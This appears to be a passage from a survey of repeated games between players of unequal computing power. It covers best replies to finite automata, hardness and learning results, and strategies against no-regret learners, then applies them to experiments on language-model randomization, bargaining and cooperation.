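Suppose player 2 knows the full design of player 1's k-state automaton. Player 2 can represent it as a directed graph whose nodes are the states. Each of player 2's actions is an edge from the current state to the next, labelled with player 2's payoff for that round. Player 2 wants to reach the cycle with the highest average payoff and stay on it. This cycle need not repeat a state, because any cycle that does can be split into shorter ones, at least one of which has an average payoff at least as high. Player 2 therefore needs a cycle of at most k rounds.

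There may be exponentially many such cycles, but player 2 doesn't have to list them. Pick a state s that player 2 can reach, and let Vₙ(q) be the most player 2 can earn in n rounds that lead from s to q. Then

Vₙ₊₁(q′) = max of [Vₙ(q) + g₂(f(q), j)] over all q and j with h(q, j) = q′.

The best average on a loop of n rounds through s is Vₙ(s)/n. Player 2 computes this for every n up to k and every reachable s, and keeps the best loop. With two actions this takes about 2k³ additions, or two billion for k = 1,000, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

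Programs that find the shortest route between two towns work in much the same way, building long routes from short ones. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, note that this method, dynamic programming, also works if a biased coin toss determines the action in each state, as long as the next state depends only on player 2's move.

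### Many opponents, uncertain opponents and small replies

A player with several opponents can treat their automata as one large automaton. With r opponents of 100 states each, the combined automaton has up to 100^r states, which is 10,000 for two opponents and 10^20 for ten. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, proves that finding a best-reply automaton takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, and is "difficult" otherwise.

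A large state space doesn't by itself rule out a fast way to find a best reply. Stronger evidence of difficulty is that the timing of many simple opponents can encode a hard logic puzzle, which is to find truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". No polynomial-time method solves this puzzle unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP.

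Each variable has its own prime number. The variable is true in rounds whose number leaves remainder 1 when divided by that prime, false if the remainder is 0, and undefined otherwise. Each clause has its own opponent, which shows heads only in rounds where the clause's three variables are all defined and make it true. If the three primes are 2, 3 and 5, the opponent cycles through 30 states and shows heads in 7 of them. Every combination of truth values comes up in some round, so there is a round in which all the opponents show heads if and only if some combination makes every clause true. If a player earns a point for betting on such a round, loses one for betting on any other and gets nothing for abstaining, its best average payoff is above zero only if such a combination exists.

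A best reply can also be hard to find against a single opponent if player 2 doesn't know which automaton the opponent is using. In *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, Ben-Porath (1990) studies two-player games in which player 2 knows only the probability of each automaton. He shows that neither finding a best reply nor checking whether a given automaton is a best reply is a polynomial problem. Both become polynomial if the number of automata in the mixture is known in advance, for example because the opponent may only use automata of a certain size.

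That exception is of limited practical use. A direct method has to track which state each of N possible automata would be in, which can take k^N combinations. Even a limit of ten states leaves up to about 3 × 10^17 strategies. The theorems on zero-sum games avoid the problem because they bound the payoff of every reply without finding the best one.

Limiting the size of the reply causes a different difficulty, even against one known automaton. If player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, a three-state machine can match every coin, while no two-state machine can match more than two thirds of them. Dynamic programming chooses the move at each step separately, but a small machine has to reuse its states, so a transition that suits one round also applies in others, where it may do harm. *On players with a bounded number of states* (Papadimitriou, 1992) is the standard reference for this version,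 and is usually cited for the result that finding the best reply of at most a given size is NP-complete. The limit matters only if it is below the opponent's number of states, because that many states are always enough for a best reply, so the problem arises only for a player replying to a larger automaton.

### A combination lock

If player 2 does not know the automaton, it has to experiment. The code-word automaton of Fortnow and Whang, mentioned earlier, works like a combination lock. They draw one whose code is cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect:

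| State | Action | Next state if player 2 cooperates | Next state if player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | defect | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | defect | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | defect | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | defect | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | defect | 1 | 5 |
| 5 (open) | cooperate | 0 | 5 |

The state's number is how many moves of the code player 2 has got right so far. Once the lock is open, player 2 earns 4 per round for as long as it defects. If player 2 knows the code, it needs only five states, one for each move, and stays in the last one forever.

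A player that doesn't know the code sees only defections until the lock opens, so its moves until then cannot depend on the code. If its strategy is deterministic, those moves follow one fixed series. There are 2^n possible codes of n moves, and a series of L moves contains at most L − n + 1 different runs of n moves. Trying every code therefore takes at least 2^n + n − 1 rounds, and a well-chosen series takes exactly that many. For n = 2, the series C, C, D, D, C contains all four codes in five rounds. The minimum is 36 rounds for n = 5, about a million for n = 20 and about 10^30 for n = 100.

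Player 2 also earns less while it searches. It gets nothing when it cooperates with a locked machine, so a full search averages about 0.5 points per round, compared with 1 for always defecting. Suppose player 2 knows that the code has 20 moves and considers all codes equally likely. Searching then raises its expected total only if the game lasts more than about 300,000 rounds.

An automaton needs far more states to search for the code than to play the best reply. As long as player 1 keeps defecting, player 2's current state determines its next n moves, so an automaton that tries every code needs at least 2^n states. For a 20-move code, that is more than a million states, although 21 are enough to open the lock and keep it open if player 2 already knows the code.

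### Tests that player 2 cannot take back

Player 2 can experiment safely with the lock, since a wrong move only wastes time. With an automaton that is not connected, player 2 has to consider the probabilities before it tests. Suppose player 1 uses either permanent retaliation or a machine that always cooperates. The two behave identically as long as player 2 cooperates, so player 2 can only tell them apart by defecting. After that, it can average 4 against the machine that always cooperates, but only 1 against permanent retaliation. Never testing gives 3 in both cases. In an endless game, the test is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that player 1 uses the machine that always cooperates is above 2/3.

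In Fortnow and Whang's method for learning an arbitrary automaton, player 2 first tries to steer the automaton into a connected group of states that it cannot leave, where no test does lasting harm. Their definition of eventual optimality includes a grace period, so any harm done on the way there does not count. This makes the standard weak. For example, a player that defects from round 1 onward against an automaton that retaliates permanently counts as eventually optimal, though it earns 1 per round when it could have earned 3.

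### What a player can learn in a reasonable time

In matching pennies, a lock has no better payoff to hide. The polynomial strategy that Fortnow and Whang found for this game works as follows:

1. Player 2 plays a fixed test series and uses player 1's responses as a label for the state that player 1's automaton has reached.
2. For each label, player 2 keeps a list of moves that won every round when it last saw the label. It plays the list and then guesses one more coin. If the guess loses, it records the other side.
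3. If a recorded move ever loses, two different states share a label. Player 2 adds the list to the end of the test series, which now separates these two states, and starts again with new labels.
4. Once a list has about k² + 3k moves, player 1's automaton must have settled into a cycle. Player 2 finds the cycle in the list and repeats it forever.

Step 3 can happen at most k(k − 1)/2 times, once for each pair of states. If player 2 doesn't know k, it starts with k = 2 and doubles its estimate whenever the procedure fails. Player 2 learns something useful from every loss, which is not true against the lock. Multiplying the bounds in the proof gives a number of rounds that is polynomial but large, on the order of k^9. Majority guessing makes few errors, but it has to go through every strategy that is still possible before each guess.

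Freund and colleagues contrast matching pennies with a game they call contract, in which player 2 earns a point only if both players choose 1. Predicting a 0 earns player 2 nothing, so player 2 has to get the automaton into states where it often plays 1.

The contrast disappears if the automaton can randomize. Suppose every locked state in the earlier machine plays heads or tails with equal probability, and the open state always plays heads. Player 2 then breaks even on average in matching pennies until it finds the code, so Freund and colleagues obtain the exponential lower bound for this game too.

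Player 2 can efficiently learn an automaton in any game if player 2's moves determine its transitions and its cover time is polynomial in the number of states. The automaton may still choose its own moves by tossing biased coins. The cover time is the number of random moves needed, from any starting state, to visit all the states with a probability above one half. A 20-move lock fails the cover time condition because random moves take more than a million rounds on average to open it. Permanent retaliation fails because no series of moves leads back to cooperation. When an automaton meets both conditions, player 2 can build an approximate copy of it and play the best cycle against the copy.

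If the automaton's transitions are random, player 2 has trouble finding a best reply even when it knows the complete design, because it cannot be sure which state the automaton is in. Freund and colleagues prove that approximating the best expected payoff over a polynomial number of rounds, to within an error on the order of 1/√n for n states, is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including the logic puzzle.

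The number of states is a poor measure of how hard an opponent is to exploit. In the contract game, Freund and colleagues consider opponents that play 1 only if player 2 made a "sacrifice" a certain number of rounds earlier, by playing 0 when the opponent played 1. An automaton for such an opponent may need exponentially many states, yet player 2 can efficiently learn to earn at least half of the best possible payoff. For example, if the opponent reacts to sacrifices made two or four rounds earlier, player 2 can alternate between making a sacrifice and collecting a point in every other round, which earns it a point every four rounds.

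A best reply can also be hard to compute even when the opponent's moves keep supplying information. *Parity with noise* is the problem of identifying a hidden set of bits from reports, some of them wrong, on whether the set contains an odd or even number of ones. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that if this problem has no polynomial-time solution, as researchers widely assume, then no polynomial-time method can learn a near-best reply to every fixed opponent with memory. The proof uses an opponent whose long-term behaviour contains a parity problem.

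Against opponents more powerful than automata, even unlimited computing time may not be enough to find a best reply. Fortnow and Whang describe a polynomial-time strategy for the prisoner's dilemma against which some reply averages 4, but no computer program averages more than 2.5. The strategy divides the game into phases that double in length and checks the possible programs for player 2 one after another. If a program would have made the move that player 2 made at an earlier checkpoint, the strategy defects for a whole phase. Any program that player 2 uses triggers such a phase infinitely often. At the end of each one, that phase makes up half of the game so far, so the program's average is at most (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

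### Finding where a sequence repeats

If the opponent ignores player 2's actions, player 2 can experiment without being punished, but still has to find out when the opponent's sequence of actions repeats. In *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata*, Peretz (2013) asks how many states and rounds this takes if the cycle has at most n rounds.

A deterministic automaton that always finds the exact length must satisfy

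(number of rounds) × (log of the number of states) ≥ n²/16.

To prove this, Peretz takes a prime p between n/4 and n/2 and considers all strings of p coins. If the automaton has too few states or rounds, there are two different strings x and y for which it reaches the same state after every p rounds, whether x or y is repeated. The automaton then cannot distinguish x, x, x, x from x, y, x, y, although the second has a cycle twice as long. When n is 10,000, an automaton with 10^20 states needs at least 94,000 rounds, more than nine times the longest possible cycle.

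Finding a large divisor of the cycle length is easier. About 2n rounds are enough, and the logarithm of the number of states only has to grow like √(n log n). The result is either the exact length or a divisor of at least √(n log n), which is about 365 for n = 10,000. If player 2 chooses its automaton at random, it can then find the exact length in about 4n rounds with probability above 1 − 1/n, using a similar number of states.

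A large divisor is also enough to exploit an oblivious opponent in matching pennies. Peretz shows that a single deterministic automaton can reach the highest match rate the entropy limit allows, and that play enters its final cycle within about 4n rounds. Neyman's earlier construction needed a random choice and on the order of n log n rounds.

### Opponents that learn

Many programs use a learning rule instead of a fixed automaton. A learner's regret is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the learner earned. The learner is no-regret if its regret per round goes to zero as the game gets longer. A common example is multiplicative weights, or Hedge, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(η × its total past payoff), where η sets how fast the learner reacts. Hedge randomizes in every round and its running totals can keep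 growing, so it is not one of the automata in G(k, m).

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a planner who knows the game can earn against a no-regret learner. They compare this with the Stackelberg value, the most the planner could get in a single play by announcing a mixed action and letting the learner choose its best reply, with ties broken in the planner's favor. They prove that the planner can secure nearly this value per round if no action of the learner is weakly dominated, meaning that other actions always do at least as well. The planner repeats its Stackelberg mix, changed slightly to make the desired reply strictly best. The learner would then build up regret if it chose anything else in more than a vanishing share of rounds.

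The planner can sometimes do much better by changing its behaviour over time. The following game is adapted from Deng and colleagues, with the planner's payoff first:

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner: top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Planner: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The planner wants the learner to choose right while the planner plays bottom, but the learner prefers middle if the planner plays bottom more than half the time.

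Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always chooses the action with the highest total so far. The planner plays top for the first half and bottom for the second:

| Rounds | Planner | Learner | Planner earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | top | left | 0 | 50 |
| 5,001 to 5,050 | bottom | left | 0 | −50 |
| 5,051 to 10,000 | bottom | right | 9,900 | 0 |

The planner averages 0.99 per round. In the first half, it gives middle such a bad record that the learner avoids it throughout the second half, when middle would be the best reply. The learner ends with a total of 0 and has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game.

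Deng and colleagues prove that a version of this plan works against every mean-based learner, including multiplicative weights. A mean-based learner rarely uses an action whose past total is far behind the best. The planner cannot beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. The same is true if the learner has no swap regret, meaning it could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another. The learner in the example does have swap regret, since it would have earned 4,950 more by choosing middle whenever it chose right.

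A planner facing more than one no-regret learner may not get even its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners and proves a replacement guarantee based on letting the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium, in which shared signals can link their actions. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the Stackelberg benchmark to learners with private information and examines when the planner can beat it with a changing strategy.

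### How hard it is to plan against a learner

Deng and colleagues describe the best plan against a mean-based learner as the solution to a control problem, in which the planner steers the running totals of the learner's actions. They leave open how to solve it. If the planner has few actions, route-finding works here too. A multiplicative-weights learner's next move depends only on how often the planner has used each of its actions. In a game of 10,000 rounds, there are about 50 million possible combinations of counts if the planner has two actions, but more than 10^135 if it has fifty.

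Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds T can guarantee a total payoff within about cT of the best possible against multiplicative weights. The theorem covers games in which the number of actions grows with T, even if only as a small fixed power of T. The proof turns a travelling-salesman problem with distances of 1 and 2 into a game. Assos and colleagues also list cases that others have solved efficiently, including games with two actions per player and learners with a small bounded memory.

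*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) extended the hardness result to a wide class of mean-based learners. The problem is still intractable even though the planner in their theorem may mix its actions in every round and only has to compete with the best sequence of unmixed actions.

Planning is easy in zero-sum games. In each round, the planner works out the learner's current probabilities and plays a single best reply to them, which earns at least the value of the game. No plan can exceed the value by more than the learner's regret, so the per-round shortfall of this rule from the best possible plan goes to zero.

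## What the results imply for AI agents of unequal capability

Size in the theorems is the number of states, but we usually describe a computer by its memory. An agent with b bits of working memory is an automaton with up to k = 2^b states, since b bits can hold 2^b different values. An opponent needs about 2^k states to predict the agent's best play in matching pennies. Storing one of 2^k states takes k bits, so the opponent needs about 2^b bits of memory.

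### From states to bits

Each extra bit for the smaller agent doubles the memory its opponent needs:

| Smaller agent's memory | Its states, k | Memory needed to predict it | k log k, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 128 bytes | 10,240 |
| 20 bits | about 10^6 | 131 kilobytes | 2 × 10^7 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 137 gigabytes | 4 × 10^13 |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 bits | 1.3 × 10^32 |

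The last column matters because a game must be much longer than k log k rounds before the theory guarantees that even an unlimited opponent wins almost every round. At a thousand rounds per second, 4 × 10^13 rounds take about 1,400 years.

A partial advantage in memory also helps little. An opponent with one gigabyte has 200 million times as much memory as the agent with 40 bits. The entropy limit on match rates still restricts the opponent to guessing right in at most 55% of rounds.

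For a language model, the closest thing to working memory is its context, the text it can take into account when it writes the next word. Suppose one model has a context of a million tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, which is nearly 17 million bits. If a rival's context is ten times as long, its number of states, m, is the tenth power of the first model's, k. Ben-Porath's theorem covers this case and implies that the rival gains almost nothing from its longer context.

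These figures don't include all the memory the smaller agent needs. Its best play is to repeat a list of k random coin tosses, and O'Connell and Stearns pointed out that it has to store that list. For the agent with 40 bits of working memory, the list takes up another 137 gigabytes. If everything has to fit into the 40 bits, the agent can repeat only about 34 tosses, and an opponent with a few more bits can record them and play them back.

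In practice the agent would use a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a secret starting number (the seed) into a long series of coin tosses. With a 128-bit seed, the first 200 tosses almost certainly fit only one seed. An opponent could find it by trying all 3 × 10^38 seeds, which takes very little memory but far too much time. If the generator is a good cryptographic one, nobody knows a much faster way. Extra memory would help the opponent little, because the obstacle is the time the search takes.

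An agent that can draw a fresh random number in each round doesn't need a seed, and the theorems don't apply to it. Memory alone should therefore rarely determine which of two AI agents wins. If one agent regularly beats another at matching pennies, the loser is probably playing much worse than its memory allows.

### How predictable language models are

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. But this randomness often has little effect on which move the model makes.

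In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models repeatedly play single rounds of matching pennies, each in a fresh conversation. Anyone can download three of them (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and the other three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The player trying to match could win two, four or eight times the base prize in one matching outcome, and always twice the base in the other.

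In equilibrium this player still chooses each action half the time, because otherwise the opponent could profit. But when the special prize was eight times the base prize, all six models tried to win it in 95% to 99.7% of replies if they reasoned before answering. In an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios, 96% of human subjects did the same.

When both matching outcomes had the same payoff, Gemma 4 picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other five models did so in at least 96% of theirs. On average, the models chose each action about half the time only because Foster had listed each one first in half of the prompts.

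In all 48 sampled replies that Foster read from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

This casts doubt on a more favourable result. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and concluded that they come close to the equilibrium mix in matching pennies. But Affonso shuffled the labels and the order of the options, so the same rigid habits could produce balanced frequencies.

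Foster then removed the opponent and told the models which probabilities to use. When Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini reasoned first, they always chose the action with the higher probability whenever the two probabilities differed. For example, when told to choose an action with probability 2/3, they chose it every time.

Showing the models their own earlier choices made them predictable in another way. When Foster asked for ten choices in a row, each at even odds, five of the six models switched between the two actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, while fair coin tosses would do so in about 12 of 48. A two-state automaton that always expects a switch would have predicted at least 80% of those five models' moves after the first, so predicting them this well takes far less than the exponential size advantage the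 theorems require.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had 11 models draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. They found that the more numbers the models had to draw, the further their samples deviated from the distribution.

### What a source of randomness changes

Foster also offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. When the prompt stated the probabilities, all six used the tool almost every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

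In matching pennies the models had to decide whether to randomize, and they often didn't. Haiku used the randomizing tool for nearly every decision. When the special prize was four or eight times the base prize, Gemma 4 used it only 7% of the time. Nemotron used it 94% of the time in those games, but chose the wrong proportions when it played the side that wins on a mismatch.

To measure how much an opponent could gain from this, Foster used half of each model's answers to choose the opponent's best fixed reply, then tested that reply on the other half. Against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, any gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The game had only one round, so Foster did not test an opponent that learns during play.

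In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a language model played many rounds of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs. The programs, unlike the model, had access to every earlier move. The model lost consistently when it chose its moves freely. When the prompt told it to write down a random string first and use that to work out its move, the programs lost their advantage and the model's average score was close to zero, the value of the game.

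The training that turns a base model into an assistant may make it easier to exploit. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) describes games of rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that is given the model's probability of making each move and plays whatever beats the most likely one. The assistants did worse than the base models, apparently because they put more probability on a single move.

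A model can also run a pseudorandom generator in its own reasoning. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the strongest models do this fairly well, but it takes a lot of computation, and the model has to carry the seed from one move to the next. The seed is part of the automaton's state, so this method uses the kind of memory that fresh randomness makes unnecessary.

A predictable player loses only if its opponent takes advantage. *Position* (2024) reports that common open models, playing against an opponent that showed rock 100 times in a row, kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. After a few rounds they could predict the next rock correctly, but they didn't act on the prediction. Those models are now old, but they show a gap between predicting and exploiting that an automaton doesn't have, since each of its states specifies an action.

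### Stronger models against weaker ones in bargaining

In bargaining both sides can gain, so a stronger agent may take a larger share, create more to share, or both. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let versions of the company's language model Claude buy and sell their belongings. The agents haggled in a chat channel, and their owners could not intervene. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

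Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People whose agent was Opus also completed about two more deals each. One broken folding bike went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus outcome and 11 the Haiku outcome, a split that could easily arise by chance.

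Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices these people had set, the instruction had no significant effect on what their items sold for. It didn't help them sell more often or buy more cheaply either.

Anthropic's employees are not typical traders. The agents also chose their own deals, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better, which Anthropic acknowledges could inflate the price differences. It is also unclear how much the people Haiku represented lost through worse prices and how much through trades that never happened.

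Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, could measure the joint gains because they set the payoffs themselves. In their game a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. When they paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the joint profit was as follows:

| | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: GPT-5-mini |
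|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: GPT-5.2** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **Buyer: GPT-5-mini** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better in both roles. As a seller facing the other model, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average and GPT-5-mini earned $680, partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer before agreeing. The mismatch did not lower joint profits. Unequal pairs reached 96.8% of the possible total and equal pairs reached 96.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

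Liang and Xu also had the top models of three companies bargain with one another, and capability poorly predicted which models gained more. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the joint profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller, although it created about as much joint profit as the other two when it bargained with a copy of itself.

Other studies differ on the effect of model size. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, and the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. When GPT-3.5 was always the buyer, the price reduction it got varied by up to 14.9% depending on the seller. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and how well it negotiates.

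The weakest models can also lose money. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject any contract that would lose it money. Their weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Two older models that do not reason before answering accepted nearly all of these contracts. A simple automatic check of each contract would therefore help their owners more than a better bargaining strategy.

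### Patience in the prompt

Liang and Xu also set each agent's patience in its prompt by stating how much of a deal's value would remain after each further round. Patience had a larger effect than capability. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer got about 67% of the joint profit when it was the more patient side and about 26% when the seller was. Swapping the models' roles moved the split by only about 17 points.

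In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the experimental conditions explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, so the result of any single negotiation remains hard to predict. Patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation.

The owner can write any level of patience into the prompt, whatever delay really costs. This fixes the agent's attitude before the other side responds, much like the commitment that favours the simpler player in Gilboa and Samet's model. But claiming great patience was not always best. When delay cost the owner 10% of the value per round, GPT-5-mini earned more as a buyer if its prompt gave the cost as 30%.

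Slow bargaining can also cancel out the benefit of a better model. The strongest group of models reached 98.9% of the possible joint profit and the weakest 91.0%, but the strongest took longer to agree. After Liang and Xu deducted the cost of delay, both groups were left with about 65%.

### A strong model among weak ones in a market

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated market in which six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The higher their average forecast, the higher the price. Each agent earned up to 1,300 points per period, depending on how accurate its forecast was. The asset's dividends justified a price of 60.

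Five of the agents were Qwen3-14B, a small model that reliably produces price bubbles when it has the market to itself. The sixth was one of two more advanced models, both of which forecast 60 or very close to it in a market of their own copies. The average earnings per period were:

| Sixth agent | Its earnings | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 2,475 |
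| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 2,349 |

Both advanced models began by forecasting 60 and stopped when this wasn't profitable. Gemini-3-Flash soon started predicting the others' forecasts and basing its own on them. GPT-5 Mini spent longer averaging the price trend with the justified price, and earned less than the weaker agents around it.

Gemini-3-Flash, which exploited the other agents more successfully, also made the market's price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini reduced them. The six agents together still earned slightly more when Gemini-3-Flash was there.

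### An unequal prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a weaker model can score higher than its partner and still do badly. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates 92.8% of the time after the other player cooperates and 4.5% of the time after the other player defects, which is close to tit-for-tat. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano almost always defects.

These two models did not play each other, but we can estimate what would happen. Affonso's example uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a player with Opus's rates cooperates in round 1 and faces an opponent that always defects. Over ten rounds, the opponent earns about 15.6 points and the player about 8.6. If the opponent had always cooperated, it would have earned about 28.

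So always defecting beats this partner but gives up almost half of the available payoff. Because the partner retaliates quickly, almost all of its loss comes in the first round.

### Cooperation near a known last round

By the counting argument, automata can cooperate in a game of known length because they have too few states to count to the last round. The language models in Affonso's experiments had no such difficulty. The prompt told them how many rounds there would be and listed everything that had happened so far. Three patterns stand out in the ten-round games:

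- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds and still cooperated in about 57% of last rounds.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of the games up to round 9. In round 10 it always defected.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

In comparable experiments, people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

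The counting argument cannot explain why Opus cooperates in the last round, because a player that knows it is in the last round needs no extra states to defect. Affonso suggests that training has led these models to treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but accepts that they may not be inclined to use backward induction. The figures for the most capable models are fairly rough, since Affonso ran each combination of model, game and opponent only once.

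Gemini 3 Pro cooperates nine times and then defects, as a ten-state automaton would to maximize its payoff against tit-for-tat. Backward induction rules out this plan as an equilibrium. Gemini can track the round number, so its earlier cooperation must be caused by something other than an inability to count, such as a prediction that the other player will reciprocate.

Smaller models seem to miss the intermediate steps. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest cooperated more when each next round was only probable than when the game had a fixed length. It seemed to recognize the type of game, but none of the models worked backwards from the last round. This result is closer to the counting argument because the models again fail to carry out the steps of backward induction, although with this prompt they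 don't need to count the rounds.

Other models start to defect just before the end. In a game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent chooses a number, and a higher number is more selfish. Their combined payoff is highest when both choose 3.75, but in the equilibrium of a single round both choose 5. One agent went up to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the last round, which is the best reply to 4.5. An automaton large enough to count the rounds would also wait until near the end, but this agent reached its final choice by reasoning about how much future was left to protect.

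Such experiments are easy to misread if the players don't know when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15 as a departure from backward induction. A correction then explained that the prompts gave the current round but never said that round 15 was the last, so the players had no known final round to reason back from.

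To test the counting argument itself, an experimenter would tell the models how long the game lasts but hide the round number and most of the history, so they had to count the rounds themselves.

### Where the automaton model stops fitting

A state count measures how much a player can keep track of. In AI, capability usually means how well a model reasons and finds good moves, and a player can have more of one without having more of the other. Most of the losses in these experiments resemble the earlier example of a player that has 10,000 states but only repeats 20 coin tosses. Such a player would need a better strategy to improve, because more memory would not help it.

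A finite automaton is sometimes a poor description even of an agent's memory. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model with 14 billion parameters plays a thirty-round prisoner's dilemma and sees only the last ten rounds. This is bounded recall, with about a million possible histories. If the model could leave notes for itself, it would be closer to an automaton.

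The theory still applies to an agent that learns during play if its program stays the same and its memory is limited, because we can treat everything it learns as part of its state. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents which update their beliefs about an opponent and learn to play best replies will eventually reach equilibrium play in an endless game. But that may take a long time, and the paper's experiments pair a model with itself, so they do not show what happens when one side learns much faster.

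A new version of the model is a greater problem for the theory, which assumes that each player commits to one machine for the whole game. Affonso found that cooperation rates fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for the later GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Gemini Flash models. An opponent that has learned to rely on an agent's cooperation, or has agreed to terms because of the agent's threats, may face an agent that plays differently after an update.

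The agents can also talk, whereas automata communicate only through their moves. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, the proportion of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the joint profit fell from 95.4% to 92.8% of the maximum. Without conversation, the typical differences between companies' models remained, but some individual models' results changed. For example, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against a copy of itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

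Average payoffs are misleading when some rounds matter much more than others. Suppose two agents play 1,000 rounds of matching pennies for one point each and then a last round for 10,000 points. If the stronger agent predicts its opponent's move in 99% of the ordinary rounds, it gains 980 points and is the clear winner by the standard of the theorems on long games. But if its opponent has saved one fair coin toss for the last round, the stronger agent has an even chance of losing about ten times that amount.

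The theorems also assume that player 1 draws a new automaton for each match, so what an opponent learns about one automaton doesn't help it in the next match. Foster points out that with copies of one language model, an opponent could study one copy's habits and use them against the others, as long as the prompts are similar. It could also try a risky test on one copy and apply the result to all the others, so even a test that does lasting harm would hurt it little overall.

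Copies may also make the same mistake at the same moment. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a stock market in which trading agents reacted to the same headline. In all but one setting, 400 agents crashed the market in every run. Using three different models gave little protection. A mixed group of 200 agents crashed the market in 92% of runs, and a mixed group of 400 crashed it in every run.

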